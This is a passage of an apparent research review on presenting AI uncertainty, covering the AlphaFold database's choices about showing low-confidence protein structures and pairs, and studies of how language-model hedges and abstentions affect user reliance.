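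Overlap between people's errors and the AI's may be part of the answer. The correlation between people's unaided estimates and the AI's scores was only 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones. The fact-checkers could search the web and GPT-4o could not, whereas the camera-trap reviewers and their model looked at the same pictures and tended to get the same ones wrong. Treating the AI's judgment as independent of one's own causes little error when the two are nearly independent. Overlap was complete in the lending experiment, yet the full score did not make specialists worse, presumably because the AI was much more accurate than they were.

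The form of the score probably mattered as well. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that a picture contains an animal. If the AI starts from even odds and its judgement is independent of the reviewer's, a calibrated score of 55% for "animal" should raise the reviewer's estimate to only 34%, so the answer stays "no". But suppose the reviewer sees only the message "AI model predicts an animal" and believes the system is right 90% of the time, as the camera-trap practice session suggested. The estimate should then rise to 79%, which changes the answer to "yes". The fact-checkers, by contrast, had answered questions to check that they understood the scores were calibrated.

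An experiment on predicting people's incomes gives some support to this explanation. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) found that 272 participants did better with any information about the AI's performance than with none. Showing its confidence, or its accuracy on similar people, also helped them tell when to trust it.

But showing a number does not always prevent harm. The radiologists in the chest X-ray study saw probabilities, and mid-range scores still made them less accurate, on a task where their evidence overlapped heavily with the AI's. Repeating the camera-trap experiment with calibrated percentages instead of bare predictions would help to identify the cause of the harm there. If the harm disappeared, the form of the message was to blame, but if it remained, the likelier cause would be that the same pictures misled both people and the model.

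## The AlphaFold database: one release that showed everything and one that did not

Researchers in the fact-checking and lending experiments could watch what each person did with each score, but the builders of a public scientific database set one policy for millions of outputs and rarely see how anyone uses them. Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), which together run the AlphaFold Protein Structure Database, chose opposite policies for two releases. In 2021 they published predictions for single proteins regardless of confidence. In March 2026 they added predictions for pairs of identical proteins, but gave only about one in thirteen a page on the website.

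A protein is a chain of amino acids, each called a residue. Most chains fold into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold predicts it from the amino acid sequence, often in minutes.

### Why DeepMind kept the doubtful predictions

According to *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind at first considered omitting AlphaFold's low-confidence predictions. It then consulted more than 30 outside specialists in fields such as biology, biosecurity and human rights, who persuaded it to keep those predictions and advised it on how to present them. Experimental biologists stressed that they needed a confidence score for each part of a structure so that they could build on the reliable parts and use other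 methods for the rest.

The decision rested on this advice, since Kavukcuoglu and colleagues report no experiment with users. It applied to roughly 300,000 structures when the database opened in July 2021 and to more than 200 million a year later. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes* list 241,070,489 structures for version 6.

### How the confidence scores work

AlphaFold's main confidence score is pLDDT, short for "predicted local distance difference test". The test compares a predicted structure with the real one by checking whether the distances between nearby atoms match. For each residue, AlphaFold estimates how well its prediction would score on this test, from 0 to 100. A pLDDT of 70 therefore means an expected test score of 70, not a 70% chance of being right.

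The website colours each residue by its score. Training notes such as cambiotraining's *Monomer structure prediction* give the usual reading of each band.

| pLDDT | Colour | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | Dark blue | Very high confidence |
| 70 to 90 | Light blue | Confident |
| 50 to 70 | Yellow | Low confidence |
| Below 50 | Orange | Probably no fixed shape |

In the human predictions, about 63% of residues score above 70, 10% fall between 50 and 70, and 28% score below 50.

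Because pLDDT is local, it can be high throughout a structure whose overall shape is wrong. Suppose a protein has two compact halves joined by a flexible link. AlphaFold may predict each half well but be unable to predict their relative position, and the displayed structure still has to place them somewhere. A second measure, predicted aligned error, helps users judge that placement. *Enabling high-accuracy protein structure prediction at the proteome scale* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the expected error in the position of residue x when the predicted and true structures are aligned on residue y. If the error is small for every x in one half and every y in the other, the arrangement of the halves is probably right. If it is consistently large, users should ignore the arrangement. The website shows these errors as a square heat map beside the structure.

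### What a filter would have removed

A filter at 50 would have removed 28% of the residues in human proteins, and a filter at 70 would have removed 37%. Many of these residues are not failed predictions, because about a third of human residues lie in disordered regions, which keep changing shape. No single structure can be right for such a region, and AlphaFold usually gives it a low score. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues advise users to treat any prediction that scores below 50 only as a possible sign of disorder. Biologists now use low scores this way, and a commentary, *Perspective on structure predictions of disorder* (2025), calls the practice very successful and a good complement to the best specialised predictors of disorder.

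But users could have learned this without the doubtful coordinates. If DeepMind had left a labelled blank wherever the score fell below 50, a biologist could have inferred disorder from the blank. The signal would have been lost only if DeepMind had withheld results without saying so, for example by leaving out whole proteins with low average scores. The argument for showing the coordinates themselves depends on whether some low-scoring structures are close to correct.

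Some are, as Williams, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures*. They sorted the low-scoring residues in the human predictions with two checks that don't rely on AlphaFold's confidence scores. The first measures packing by counting the contacts a residue and its neighbours make with other parts of the protein. Real proteins fold tightly, so a region that touches nothing is suspect. The count leaves out contacts within a single helix or sheet, because otherwise an isolated helix would seem well packed. The second check looks for bond angles and twists that are rare or impossible in real proteins.

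| Type of low-scoring region | Packed against the rest? | Many geometry errors? | Value of the coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-predictive | Yes | No | Can be close to the real structure |
| Pseudostructure | No | No | Doubtful, though it resembles real structure |
| Barbed wire | No | Yes | None |
| Unphysical (rare) | Yes | Yes | Low; parts of the chain may pass through each other |

The name "barbed wire" describes the wide, spiky loops in these regions. Williams and colleagues suspect that AlphaFold made no real prediction there and joined the residues together by default.

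Williams and colleagues looked for experimental structures to check whether near-predictive regions are close to correct. They found 551 human predictions with a near-predictive stretch of at least 30 residues. Of these proteins, 129 had an experimental structure, but only 35 of those structures covered a substantial part of the low-scoring region. The researchers describe several good matches among the 35 but don't give an overall success rate. The most striking matches come from a group of proteins that helps cells start making other proteins. The prediction for one of them had very low scores but matched a structure from electron microscopy very well, apart from some distorted loops.

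Experimental structures may be scarce because proteins that behave well in the laboratory are mostly ones that AlphaFold predicts with confidence, and because many near-predictive regions may fold only when they bind a partner. The researchers found four newer structures that scientists had built using near-predictive regions as part of a starting model. Those regions fitted the experimental data well, but these tests are less independent because a starting model can bias the resulting structure. In one of the four, however, the region matched the new data even though an older experiment on a fragment of the protein had found a different shape.

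The same cases show that doubtful coordinates are most useful to people who can check them independently, such as crystallographers. A crystallographer often needs an approximate model to turn X-ray data into a structure, and Williams and colleagues cite work in which residues with scores as low as 40 were useful for this. A bad model usually fails to fit the data, which gives crystallographers a check on the AI that the camera-trap reviewers and the radiologists lacked.

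No single pLDDT threshold would have kept the useful regions and removed the rest. Barbed wire is more common than near-predictive structure below a score of about 50 and less common above it. A cutoff at 50 would remove most of the barbed wire, but pseudostructure occurs at every score from 20 to 70. Separating pseudostructure from near-predictive structure takes a packing check, which needs the coordinates. The software that Williams and colleagues wrote to sort the regions works on any AlphaFold2 prediction because the coordinates are included.

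### The costs of showing everything

Pseudostructure can mislead because the database's viewer draws many of these stretches as ribbons, the standard way to depict the helices and strands of a real protein. A specialist who looks closely will see that the helices are stretched and that the hydrogen bonds that should hold them together are weak or missing. Someone else may see a yellow or orange helix and conclude, despite the warning colour, that the protein has a helix there.

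The 2025 commentary describes two opposite mistakes. Some people treat low-confidence regions as a realistic picture of the protein, while others dismiss them as "spaghetti". These correspond to automation bias and under-reliance, but the commentary gives no figures for how common either is. DeepMind's evidence is no stronger. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they knew of no misuse or harm, but a database's builders would seldom hear about an error such as an overinterpreted helix.

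AlphaFold also predicts structures with high confidence for regions that have no stable structure. In human proteins, about 14% of the residues that a leading disorder predictor classes as disordered have a pLDDT of 70 or more, and 4.5% have 90 or more. In regions that experiments have shown to be disordered, the share at 70 or more is close to 30%. For example, AlphaFold predicts helices with high scores in alpha-synuclein, a protein linked to Parkinson's disease, but nuclear magnetic resonance measurements find no stable structure.

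A filter at 70 would have let all these errors through, so they did not result from showing doubtful outputs. Many of the predicted structures are also correct in a different setting, because some disordered regions fold when they bind a partner or undergo a chemical change. In about 350 regions known to do this, AlphaFold gives scores of 70 or more to nearly 60% of residues, and in the cases researchers have checked closely, its structure tends to resemble the folded state. A high score can therefore mean that a region can take a shape rather than that it usually has it, and the colour scheme does not distinguish between the two.

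### The 2026 release: three tests for a page on the website

Most proteins work by joining with others, so in 2026 the database's builders, with the chip company NVIDIA and Seoul National University, began adding complexes. *AlphaFold Database expands to proteome-scale quaternary structures* (Han, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports predictions for 23,441,822 pairs of identical proteins (homodimers) and 7,620,644 pairs of different proteins (heterodimers) from 4,777 proteomes. A proteome is the full set of proteins that an organism can make.

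Modelling two copies of a protein together can greatly change the prediction. A slime mould protein averaged a pLDDT of 51 when AlphaFold modelled it alone and 86 when it modelled two copies, because each chain supplies a piece that completes the other's fold. The low score in the first release correctly indicated that a partner was missing.

For the identical pairs, Han and colleagues matched every protein of suitable length with a copy of itself. They had no evidence that most of these proteins pair up in nature, and AlphaFold-Multimer, the version of AlphaFold that handles complexes, places two chains together whether or not they do. To recognise the real pairs, the researchers set three conditions that a pair had to meet to get a page on the website.

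The main one uses ipSAE, a score from 0 to 1. It summarises the predicted aligned error between the two chains, counting only residues whose relative position AlphaFold predicts with fairly high confidence. Disordered tails therefore distort it less than they distort ipTM, the older interface score. The result depends on which chain comes first, so Han and colleagues calculated it both ways and required the lower value to be at least 0.6. They also required an average pLDDT of at least 70 and no more than 10 clashes, which are places where the backbones of the chains come impossibly close together.

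Only 7.5% of the identical pairs met all three conditions. The website labels these pairs by their ipSAE, mainly to help people unfamiliar with confidence scores.

| ipSAE | Label on the website | Pairs | Share of all predicted identical pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | Very high confidence | 972,625 | 4.1% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | Confident | 438,879 | 1.9% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | Low confidence | 342,738 | 1.5% |
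| Below 0.6, or failed another condition | No page | 21,687,580 | 92.5% |

The second release shows some doubtful predictions with a warning and provides the most doubtful only in bulk files. Some predictions in the "low confidence" band are useful. For a bacterial protein that probably controls genes, modelling two copies raised the average pLDDT from 56 to 85, but the ipSAE was only 0.63. Han and colleagues think the interface is uncertain because the prediction leaves out the DNA that the pair would bind. Proteins of this type commonly work in pairs, so the prediction is a good lead, and a cutoff of 0.7 would have withheld it.

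### How many real pairs the cutoff misses

Han and colleagues chose the ipSAE cutoff using proteins whose state, paired or single, is known from experiment. To limit overlap with AlphaFold-Multimer's training data, they used structures released after September 2021, which gave them 1,968 pairs of identical proteins and 2,211 proteins that stay single. At a cutoff of 0.6, 85.9% of the proteins that passed were real pairs (*precision*), and 65.5% of the real pairs passed (*recall*).

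| | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Real pairs (1,968) | about 1,289 | about 679 |
| Single proteins (2,211) | about 212 | about 1,999 |

The cutoff therefore excludes about 2,000 false pairs but also about 680 real ones. The researchers judged each possible cutoff by its F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall, which stayed nearly level up to 0.6 and then dropped sharply. Somewhat lower cutoffs would have scored about as well, letting in more real pairs and more false ones. The 0.6 cutoff, which earlier work had also used, is about the strictest possible before the score drops. F1 doesn't account for how much harm each kind of error does, whereas Chow's rule would base the cutoff on that harm.

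Nearly half the proteins in this test were real pairs, but the share in nature may be much lower. Schweke and colleagues (2024), in *An atlas of protein homo-oligomerization across domains of life*, estimated that about 45% of the proteins in one bacterium and one archaeon (another kind of single-celled organism) join with copies of themselves, but only 20% of those in two eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Suppose 200 of 1,000 candidates are real pairs and the cutoff works as it did in the test. It would pass 65.5% of the real pairs, or 131, and 9.6% of the other 800, or about 77. Only 131 of the 208 entries would then be real, a precision of 63%, and more than a third would be false. With 45% real pairs, precision would be about 85%.

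A second test of similar scores gave a slightly better result. *Reliable identification of homodimers using AlphaFold* (2025) reports that scores based on ipSAE identified 62% of real pairs and passed 5% of the others. If 20% of the pairs were real, precision would be about 76%.

These percentages may not hold for the database, though, because they don't match the share of candidates that passed. If the cutoff passes 9.6% of false pairs, nearly 10% of candidates should have passed even if none were real, and 21% if a fifth were. Only 7.5% passed all three conditions. The pLDDT condition excluded only about 15% of the data, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. The proteins with experimental structures are ones that scientists managed to purify and study, and ipSAE evidently behaves differently on the rest. It may pass fewer false pairs, fewer real ones, or both.

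If at least a fifth of the 23.4 million candidates are real, there are at least 4.7 million real pairs. The website has 1.75 million entries, so even if all of them are correct, it leaves out at least 2.9 million real pairs, or about one in seven of the candidates without a page. This estimate does not depend on the test, but it is only as reliable as the 20% figure, which comes from AlphaFold predictions and includes proteins that form larger groups.

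Those larger groups are a likely source of misses. *High-Throughput Prediction of Protein–Protein Interactions Uncovers Hidden Molecular Networks* took 135 proteins known to form groups of three or more identical copies and modelled them as pairs. Their ipTM was often around 0.6, while 72% of true pairs scored 0.8 or more. The paper also found that ipSAE falls towards zero once ipTM drops below 0.6. A middling score may therefore mean that AlphaFold modelled the right partner but the wrong number of copies, which is useful to someone who can run the model again with three.

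### Fewer entries for animals, plants and fungi

Identical pairs passed more than three times as often in bacteria and archaea as in eukaryotes. Han and colleagues suggest that bacterial and archaeal proteins are shorter and more compact than eukaryotic ones and more often pair with identical copies of themselves. Eukaryotic proteins also tend to have more disordered regions.

A real difference in how often proteins pair up probably explains only part of this gap. If 45% of bacterial candidates and 20% of eukaryotic ones were real, and the cutoff worked equally well on both, about 35% and 21% would pass, a ratio of 1.7. The observed ratio is above 3, which suggests that real pairs are also less likely to pass the cutoff in eukaryotes. The comparison is rough because the estimates cover only four proteomes, but it fits the warning by Sargeant and colleagues that a single threshold can withhold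 too much for one group. Here, that would hurt people who study human or crop proteins.

### Why pairs of different proteins had to wait

Han and colleagues applied the same three conditions to the 7.6 million pairs of different proteins, and 56,956 (0.7%) passed. They did not add these pairs to the website because they did not trust the high scores.

The candidates came from STRING, a database that rates the evidence for interactions between proteins, and it was encouraging that pairs with stronger evidence passed more often. However, pairs also passed more often when the two proteins had similar lengths and sequences. The conditions favoured pairs that resembled two copies of one protein, the kind the researchers had used to tune them. Some of this pattern may be real, since related proteins do join together, but the data cannot show how much. Han and colleagues call these predictions "tentatively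 high-confidence" and plan to set new cutoffs for them.

As in the hospital experiment, evidence of a specific weakness is a better reason to withhold than a low score alone.

### The 18 million other predictions, and what has appeared since

The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), of which EMBL-EBI is a part, announced the release on 16 March 2026. The figures in EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database* differ from those in the paper.

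| | Announcement | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| All predicted pairs | 30 million | 31.1 million |
| Identical pairs on the website | 1.7 million | 1.75 million |
| Other identical pairs | 18 million | 21.7 million |
| Pairs of different proteins | 10.3 million (the remainder) | 7.6 million |

Neither rounding nor failed predictions can account for a gap of 3.7 million among the lower-confidence identical pairs. Han and colleagues put the failures at under 5%, or at most 1.2 million of the identical pairs. For pairs of different proteins, the announcement may reflect an earlier stage of the work, since the researchers started from 10.1 million STRING entries and dropped those they could not match to their protein sequences. The paper's exact counts are safer to use.

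According to Han and colleagues, the identical pairs that failed the conditions are available with their scores as bulk files on EMBL-EBI's file server. Researchers who want to analyse millions of structures lose little, but a biologist who wants one pair has more trouble, because AlphaFold DB's *Downloads* page describes such collections as archives that are split into chunks and vary in availability between datasets.

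The website first showed pairs of different proteins in September 2026, when it added a collection of viral complexes. Han, Narain and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic exploration of predicted quaternary structures within pandemic-relevant viral proteomes*, tested their method on viral proteins and then made about 1.7 million predictions for 2,812 viral proteomes. They put 5,279 pairs of different proteins and 2,749 identical pairs on the website, about 0.5% of the total, and offered the full set as a bulk download. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* home page lists another 4,681 identical viral pairs from a separate project. According to the same page, the next update, in October 2026, added notes from the scientific literature about individual residues but no new complexes. By then, no announced update had included the 56,956 tentative pairs from the March study.

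A pair may be missing from the website because AlphaFold-Multimer gave it a low score, because the run failed, or because the protein was too long or came from an organism outside the study. A biologist searching the site could take the absence as a "no", as the clinicians in the hospital experiment may have done, and conclude that the protein does not pair with itself.

### AlphaMissense: a label for the uncertain middle

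The database also includes predictions from AlphaMissense, a 2023 DeepMind model that estimates how likely swapping one amino acid for another in a human protein is to cause disease. It gives each possible change a score between 0 and 1 and one of three labels: likely benign, likely pathogenic or ambiguous. Users see the score even when the label is "ambiguous".

This resembles the yes-or-no version of Chow's rule, except that the system marks the doubtful cases instead of withholding them. The scores are published along with the categories, so users who need a different cutoff can set one. This matters because in the lending experiment, coarse categories helped only when the cutoff was well chosen. A doctor could still misread "ambiguous" as meaning that the change is moderately harmful, when it means only that the model could not classify the change confidently. According to the database's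 disclaimer, neither AlphaFold nor AlphaMissense data are approved for any clinical use.

### Why the two releases differed

The strongest reason for treating pairs differently from single proteins is that a low score for a pair casts doubt on whether the two chains join at all. Most low-scoring pairs probably do not form in nature. The single proteins in the first release all exist, and a low score in one region leaves the rest of the structure usable, so withholding whole entries would have discarded good predictions along with bad ones.

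Storage is a less convincing explanation. The 21.7 million failed pairs would have added about 9% to the 241 million single-protein entries, and EMBL-EBI stores the structures anyway. Building and maintaining a page for each pair would take some resources, but Han and colleagues do not give this as a reason.

They do mention "the risk of over-interpretation in routine biological use". The audience has grown: DeepMind counted hundreds of thousands of visitors in 2022, and EMBL now reports more than 3.4 million users. Pairs are also harder to judge than single proteins. EMBL-EBI's webinar *Confidence metrics used in the AlphaFold Database multimers* covers five scores for complexes and warns that interpreting them requires care. A false pair may also do more harm than a false helix, because someone might spend months trying to confirm the relationship it suggests between molecules.

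But the first release also had many inexperienced users, and its builders still showed them colour-coded pseudostructure. Nobody appears to have compared how biologists do with and without the low-scoring predictions in either release, so the claim that novices need protection from doubtful pairs is plausible but untested. As a milder form of protection, the page for each single protein could have a note that AlphaFold-Multimer had modelled two copies of it, along with the ipSAE, an explanation that a low value does not rule out a real pair, and a link to the file. Visitors would then know that a prediction existed without seeing a persuasive picture of a doubtful complex.

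## Language-model answers: hedging, abstaining and how users respond

The AlphaFold website can use colour to mark the doubtful parts of a structure. A language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, usually gives its user only text, so any doubt has to go into the wording. If someone asks when a bridge opened, the model can reply in one of three ways:

- a plain answer: "The bridge opened in 1894."
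- a hedged answer: "I'm not sure, but I think the bridge opened in 1894."
- an abstention: "I don't know when the bridge opened."

A plain answer carries no warning about uncertainty. Users always notice when a model abstains, because they asked a question and got no answer, but a model can leave a doubtful detail out of a longer reply without telling the user. A hedged answer includes a warning, but the user has to guess how much doubt a phrase like "I'm not sure" expresses.

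### What readers infer from a plain answer

There is often a usable confidence score behind a plain answer, but the reader never sees it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of that information reaches the reader. They calculated each score from the probabilities the model gave to its possible answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions at levels from high school to professional exams, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The age of these models matters less because the experiment is mainly about readers.

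In the first part, 122 people read each question with the model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. On the multiple-choice questions, they generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It was 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own scores and about 0.59 to 0.60 for the readers' estimates, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

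The researchers had chosen questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. Someone used to a more reliable chatbot would naturally overestimate their accuracy, which may explain part of the overconfidence. It doesn't explain why readers' judgments were so much less accurate than the scores for identifying wrong answers.

Readers also took length as a sign of quality. In the second part, another 179 people saw answers in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the median long explanation had 115 words and the median short one had 34, while the third version had no explanation, only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", in about nine words. People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than none. But the extra text did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones, as the AUROC was 0.54 with long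 explanations and 0.57 with none. Adding a hedge to a long, fluent explanation may therefore have less effect because of the explanation's length.

### How much a hedge changes reliance

Small changes in an answer's wording can greatly affect how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers that opened with different phrases.

| Opening words | People who relied on the answer |
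|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Almost nobody relied on "I'm not 100% sure", perhaps because of the "maybe", although the phrase could truthfully describe an answer with a 95% chance of being right. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so only the large differences mean much.

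A hedge that makes people rely less on an answer does not necessarily make them more accurate. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 404 people. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could consult any source. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers, with links to sources, from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half the questions. One of these groups saw only unhedged answers. In the second, half the answers had a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in the third, half had an impersonal hedge such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

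People who saw first-person hedges were less confident in the system, less likely to agree with it, and gave more correct answers than people who saw only plain replies. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects in the same direction, none statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that the two wordings differ. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* says this experiment found no gain in accuracy, but Kim and colleagues report one for the first-person wording.

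The gain is surprising because the hedges fell on right and wrong answers equally often, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. The likely explanation is that a system that is right half the time on yes-or-no questions is no better than a coin toss, and participants had better sources available. Suppose hedges lead people to check 20 more answers in every 100, and people who check are right 70% of the time. They gain four correct answers if the system is right 50% of the time, but lose five if it is right 95% of the time. This explanation fits an exploratory analysis that attributes the gain to people following fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still followed some.

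People who cannot check the answers gain much less. Steyvers and colleagues also estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence score. They kept only the judgements in which a participant happened to see "not sure" on a low-scoring answer, "somewhat sure" on a middling one or "sure" on a high-scoring one. In this subset, participants' confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is a simulation, because no participant used a system whose wording always matched its score.

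Even with matched wording, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most had no specialist knowledge, and participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the reader can look it up, ask someone or put off the decision.

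### Hedges on wrong answers and on right ones

If hedges work by prompting people to check, they should help most when the answer is wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* tests this with a puzzle. A person sees a target pattern and describes its pieces one at a time to an AI system, which chooses from 24 easily confused pieces and replies with a message. The person cannot see which piece the system chose.

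The researchers showed recorded exchanges to 210 people in the UK, divided into five groups of 41 to 43 that each saw a different version. For each reply, participants judged whether the AI had chosen the intended piece. They also said whether they would accept the move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. The AI had chosen correctly in only about 36% of cases.

| What people saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves | Good decisions per 100 moves |
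|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 42 |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 56 |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 67 |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 68 |

The last column is based on the assumption that 36 of every 100 moves are correct. A good decision means accepting a correct move or not accepting a wrong one.

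In the third version, the researchers used the right answers to hedge about half the wrong moves and none of the correct ones. People accepted 34% of the hedged moves, down from 59% with the description alone. They accepted correct moves almost as often as before. They also accepted fewer of the wrong moves that had no hedge, 37% instead of 51%, perhaps because seeing some hedges made them more careful. With well-placed hedges, people did about as well as those who could see the board.

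A working system cannot identify which of its answers are wrong, so the researchers also tried hedges based on the model's own uncertainty. They had the model estimate how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when the probability was spread over many pieces. They hedged 29 wrong moves and 13 correct ones this way. Acceptance fell from 87% to 49% on the correct moves and from 57% to 41% on the wrong ones, though the drop on wrong moves could be due to chance. The researchers did not test the correct moves separately, so those figures are descriptive only.

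About 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves, so the hedges were almost no help in identifying wrong moves. The model's stated beliefs separated right from wrong choices modestly well across all the recorded moves, with an AUROC of 0.65, but did no better than guessing on the moves in this experiment. The result shows that nearly random hedges can do harm, but somewhat more informative hedges might have helped.

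With the model's own hedges, people accepted about four fewer wrong moves per 100 and questioned about seven more correct ones than with the description alone, though these differences were not statistically significant. The hedges would still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong move were more than about one and a half times as bad as questioning a correct one. That seems plausible in a puzzle, where a question takes seconds and a wrong piece spoils the pattern.

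The precise description cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points without using any estimate of the model's uncertainty. It left acceptance of correct moves unchanged, because people could compare the piece described with the one they had asked for. It would also work on mistakes that the model makes without showing uncertainty. In a separate test, adding similar-looking pieces raised errors from 19% to 50% but barely raised the model's stated uncertainty, because the model often chose one wrong lookalike with about as much confidence as it chose the right piece.

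### Can people learn to correct a biased signal?

A model may also be consistently too sure or too cautious, and readers might learn to allow for that. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this with 200 people. On each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots for a second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence score. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether their judgement was correct. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the score was the only clue to whether the AI was right.

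The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but the meaning of its scores differed.

| AI's confidence scores | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| No overall bias | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Within 50 trials, people learned to correct for scores that were too high or too low. Reversed scores were much harder to correct for, and 44% of the group that saw them never learned to use them, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

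Li and Steyvers describe this learning with an equation that turns the AI's stated confidence c into the chance v that a person gives the AI of being right:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c)).

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to differences in its confidence. After each trial, the model adjusts both in proportion to how surprising the outcome was. At a stated confidence of 50% the last term is zero, so b alone determines what the person believes. At the start, people took "50%" to mean about 65%. By the end, they were mentally rescaling the AI's scores, as engineers do with a model's scores. The estimated values of b imply that they then took "50%" to mean about 13% if the AI's scores had been too high and about 92% if they had been too low.

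Chatbot users would find this harder, because they see words more often than numbers and rarely learn straight away whether an answer was right. The scores in the dots experiment also separated right answers from wrong ones so well that perfect use of them would have given 97% accuracy. Practice can help people correct for a biased signal, but it cannot help with hedges like those in the puzzle experiment, which hardly distinguished right moves from wrong ones.

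### The case against hedging

Critics of hedging argue that a warning on every answer carries no information. If a model gets 80 out of 100 answers right and hedges them all, a hedged answer still has an 80% chance of being right.

The usual reply is that this happens when hedges are poorly placed. If the same model hedges only 25 of its 100 answers, and 15 of those are wrong, then 40% of the hedged answers are right, compared with about 93% of the unhedged ones. A reader with time to check 25 answers can find 15 of the 20 errors by checking the hedged ones, instead of about five by checking at random. If only six of the hedged answers are wrong, the hedges are almost useless, because checking those answers finds only about one more error than checking at random.

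The puzzle experiment supports this reply, since the same kind of hedge helped when the researchers placed it on errors but not when it followed the model's weak estimate of its own uncertainty. But placing hedges well requires a good estimate. For the three models in that study, hedging whenever estimated uncertainty was above its median would have flagged 57% to 68% of the wrong moves, but also 41% to 48% of the correct ones. The confidence scores in the quiz experiment were better, so a builder might reasonably hedge answers to factual questions and rely on precise descriptions in a task like the puzzle.

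In the medical-question experiment, randomly placed hedges made people more accurate, which complicates both sides of the argument. If the hedges worked only by lowering trust in the system, a general warning at the start of the session might have worked as well without interrupting the answers, but the experiment did not include one.

Critics also say that users dislike hedges. *Relying on the Unreliable* argues that training on human ratings penalises expressions of uncertainty, which is one reason models seldom hedge. Placing hedges better would reduce the annoyance of needless warnings, but even a justified warning may disappoint a reader who wants an answer. A company that judges its product by users' trust would dislike the drop in confidence that Kim and colleagues measured, even though it accompanied better answers in their experiment.

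### What abstaining does to the advice that remains

Readers have to evaluate a hedged answer but not an abstention, and this difference may affect how they treat the system's other answers. The clearest test is a personal-finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues. After an AI adviser had twice displayed "No advice available", people who rated their financial skill highly accepted its later advice 15 points more often than similar people whose adviser had never abstained, while everyone else accepted it slightly less often.

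The adviser abstained at random, and in every group its advice always pointed to one of two good options. The difference therefore comes from how people respond to an adviser that sometimes abstains, and to being told that it does so for a good reason, not from better advice. The effect might be different without that explanation.

The researchers recruited 600 people and excluded those who failed checks that they were human, were paying attention and understood the instructions. Of the remaining 455, 242 had the abstaining adviser and 213 had one that always advised. The "experts" were the 115 people with the highest self-ratings. The researchers deliberately recruited extra people who were likely to have high or low financial skill, so the averages don't describe the general public.

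The researchers' main preregistered prediction was that abstention would have a more positive effect on self-rated experts than on others. The data supported this (p = 0.016), although the drop among the others was not significant by itself. The pattern depended on people's belief in their skill, and it disappeared when the researchers replaced self-ratings with the accuracy of people's first answers.

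Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to cognitive burden, the effort of repeatedly comparing the AI's advice with one's own view. After the last decision, participants rated this burden from 1 to 5. Self-rated experts gave an average of 2.6 with constant advice and 2.1 with the abstaining adviser, while the others averaged 2.8 with both. This fits the theory, but the researchers estimate that lower burden raised experts' acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, out of a total difference of 15. Because the ratings came at the end, people who had accepted more advice may also have remembered it as less effort.

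Over repeated decisions, experts seem to have kept accepting advice at a steady rate from the adviser that sometimes abstained, but less often from the one that always gave advice. When an expert's first answer was wrong, acceptance in the abstaining group went from 61% before the first abstention to 67% afterwards. In the other group, it fell from 57% to 41% over the same stages. This comparison covers 182 decisions and was not one of the study's three hypotheses, and the fall from 57% to 41% was not quite significant by itself (p = 0.08).

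The constant adviser also disagreed with people roughly three times as often, which could have irritated the experts. The researchers found that experts who encountered more disagreement were no less likely to accept advice later, but that group had only 55 experts, so the check could easily have missed an effect.

An exploratory analysis suggests that abstention also improved the experts' final answers on the last two decisions, but the researchers' figures for the whole session are less favourable.

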